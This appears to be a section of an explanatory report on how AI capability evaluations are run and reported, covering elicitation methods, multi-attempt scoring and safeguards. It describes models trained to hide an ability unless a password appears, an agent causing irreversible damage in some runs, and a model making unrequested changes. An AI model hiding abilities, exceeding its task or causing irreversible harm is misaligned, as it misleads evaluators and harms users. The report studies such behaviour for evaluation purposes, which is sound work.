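| Several samples | Whether the right answer is rare or missing | One response per sample | The same obstacle may affect every sample |
| A rephrased question | Whether the wording matters | A second wording | Often changes little |
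| A reversed question | Whether recall works in both directions | A reversed question with only one right answer | Failure may only be a recall problem |
| Thinking | Facts that the model can't recall directly | Many more tokens | The model may work out or guess the answer |
| A recognition question | Facts that the model can't recall at all | Plausible wrong options | Guessing |
| A rating of a supplied answer | Whether the model accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | Right and wrong answers to rate | Some models accept nearly everything |

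Calderon and colleagues used all of these except the last. Testing one leading model on 2,150 facts cost them about $500, or 23 cents per fact, for 160 responses per fact across ten tasks. They shuffled the options in the recognition questions so that the right one appeared twice in each of the four positions. A model that always picked the first option would therefore score 25%.

Their results suggest that if a strong model gets a simple factual question wrong, switching on thinking is probably more useful than rephrasing the question. Rephrasing made no significant difference, while thinking helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 19 percentage points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was 20 points on the least-visited pages and 11 on the most-visited.

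Outside simple facts, it is harder to tell whether a test has missed something, because nobody has a list of what the model can do. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) gets around this by training models to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password. Better prompts brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, even in models trained with a method that made it harder to recover, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, did not. Failure with one method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, even if the method is sophisticated. However, these models were trained to hide an ability, so the methods may rank differently for ordinary recall failures.

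### How laboratories report attempts

Developers' reports in 2026 mix single-attempt and many-attempt scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mostly gives the average of five trials at default sampling settings and maximum effort. For one set of physics problems, it gives the average of 16 attempts. These averages are single-attempt scores, because averaging makes the estimate more precise without giving the model credit for its best try.

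Maximum effort doesn't always raise a model's score, though it is meant to show the model near its best. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher levels it made more unrequested changes, which count as failures on the test.

An average success rate can also hide how predictable each task is. Fable 5.1 succeeded 52.6% of the time on a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, but Anthropic reports that a given model solves about two thirds of these tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. So for most of the tasks, one attempt is a fairly good guide to the next.

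OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. For each flaw, the score counts how many of 16 steps the model demonstrated across five attempts, and gives full credit if any attempt ran arbitrary code. A model can therefore score 100% even if some of its attempts fail. If each attempt had a 40% chance of full success, five attempts would include at least one success 92% of the time.

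Even a success can be misleading evidence about a particular ability. Astra failed to build a working attack using one flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated the score, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

Both companies also test versions with fewer safeguards to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. How refusals are scored can matter as much as the number of attempts. On questions about fixing laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48% when refusals counted as failures and 63% when the score was adjusted for them.

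These choices make negative results difficult to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero success. Anthropic's result counted tasks solved at least once in 30 tries, Google's allowed between 5 and 30 tries depending on difficulty, and OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. According to the paper, a reported 0% without the number of tries or a rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no successes. The examples don't show how common each practice is, because the paper used the earliest suitable document from each developer.

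### When a single response is the right measure

A single response is the right thing to measure when a user will ask once and act on the answer, because a fact that the model could have recalled with a better prompt doesn't help that user. Evaluators should use the prompts and settings that users will have, and average over many first responses.

Such a test should include the safeguards too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic tests whichever version suits the question. On one set of command-line tasks, Mythos succeeded 60.9% of the time and Fable 55.8%. Mythos's score is closer to the model's underlying ability, and Fable's is closer to what most users would get.

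An agent's first attempt matters even more if a mistake can't be undone. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested agents on 20 tasks and recorded irreversible damage. The most capable model did damage on only one task, and it did no damage in 84% of runs on that task. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. A user who runs the agent once on that task faces a 16% risk of damage, even though the agent can also produce safe runs.

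A single response is too lenient a test for deliberate misuse because an attacker can keep trying. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to such attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. A model that resisted each attempt 99% of the time, independently, would resist all 100 out of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.
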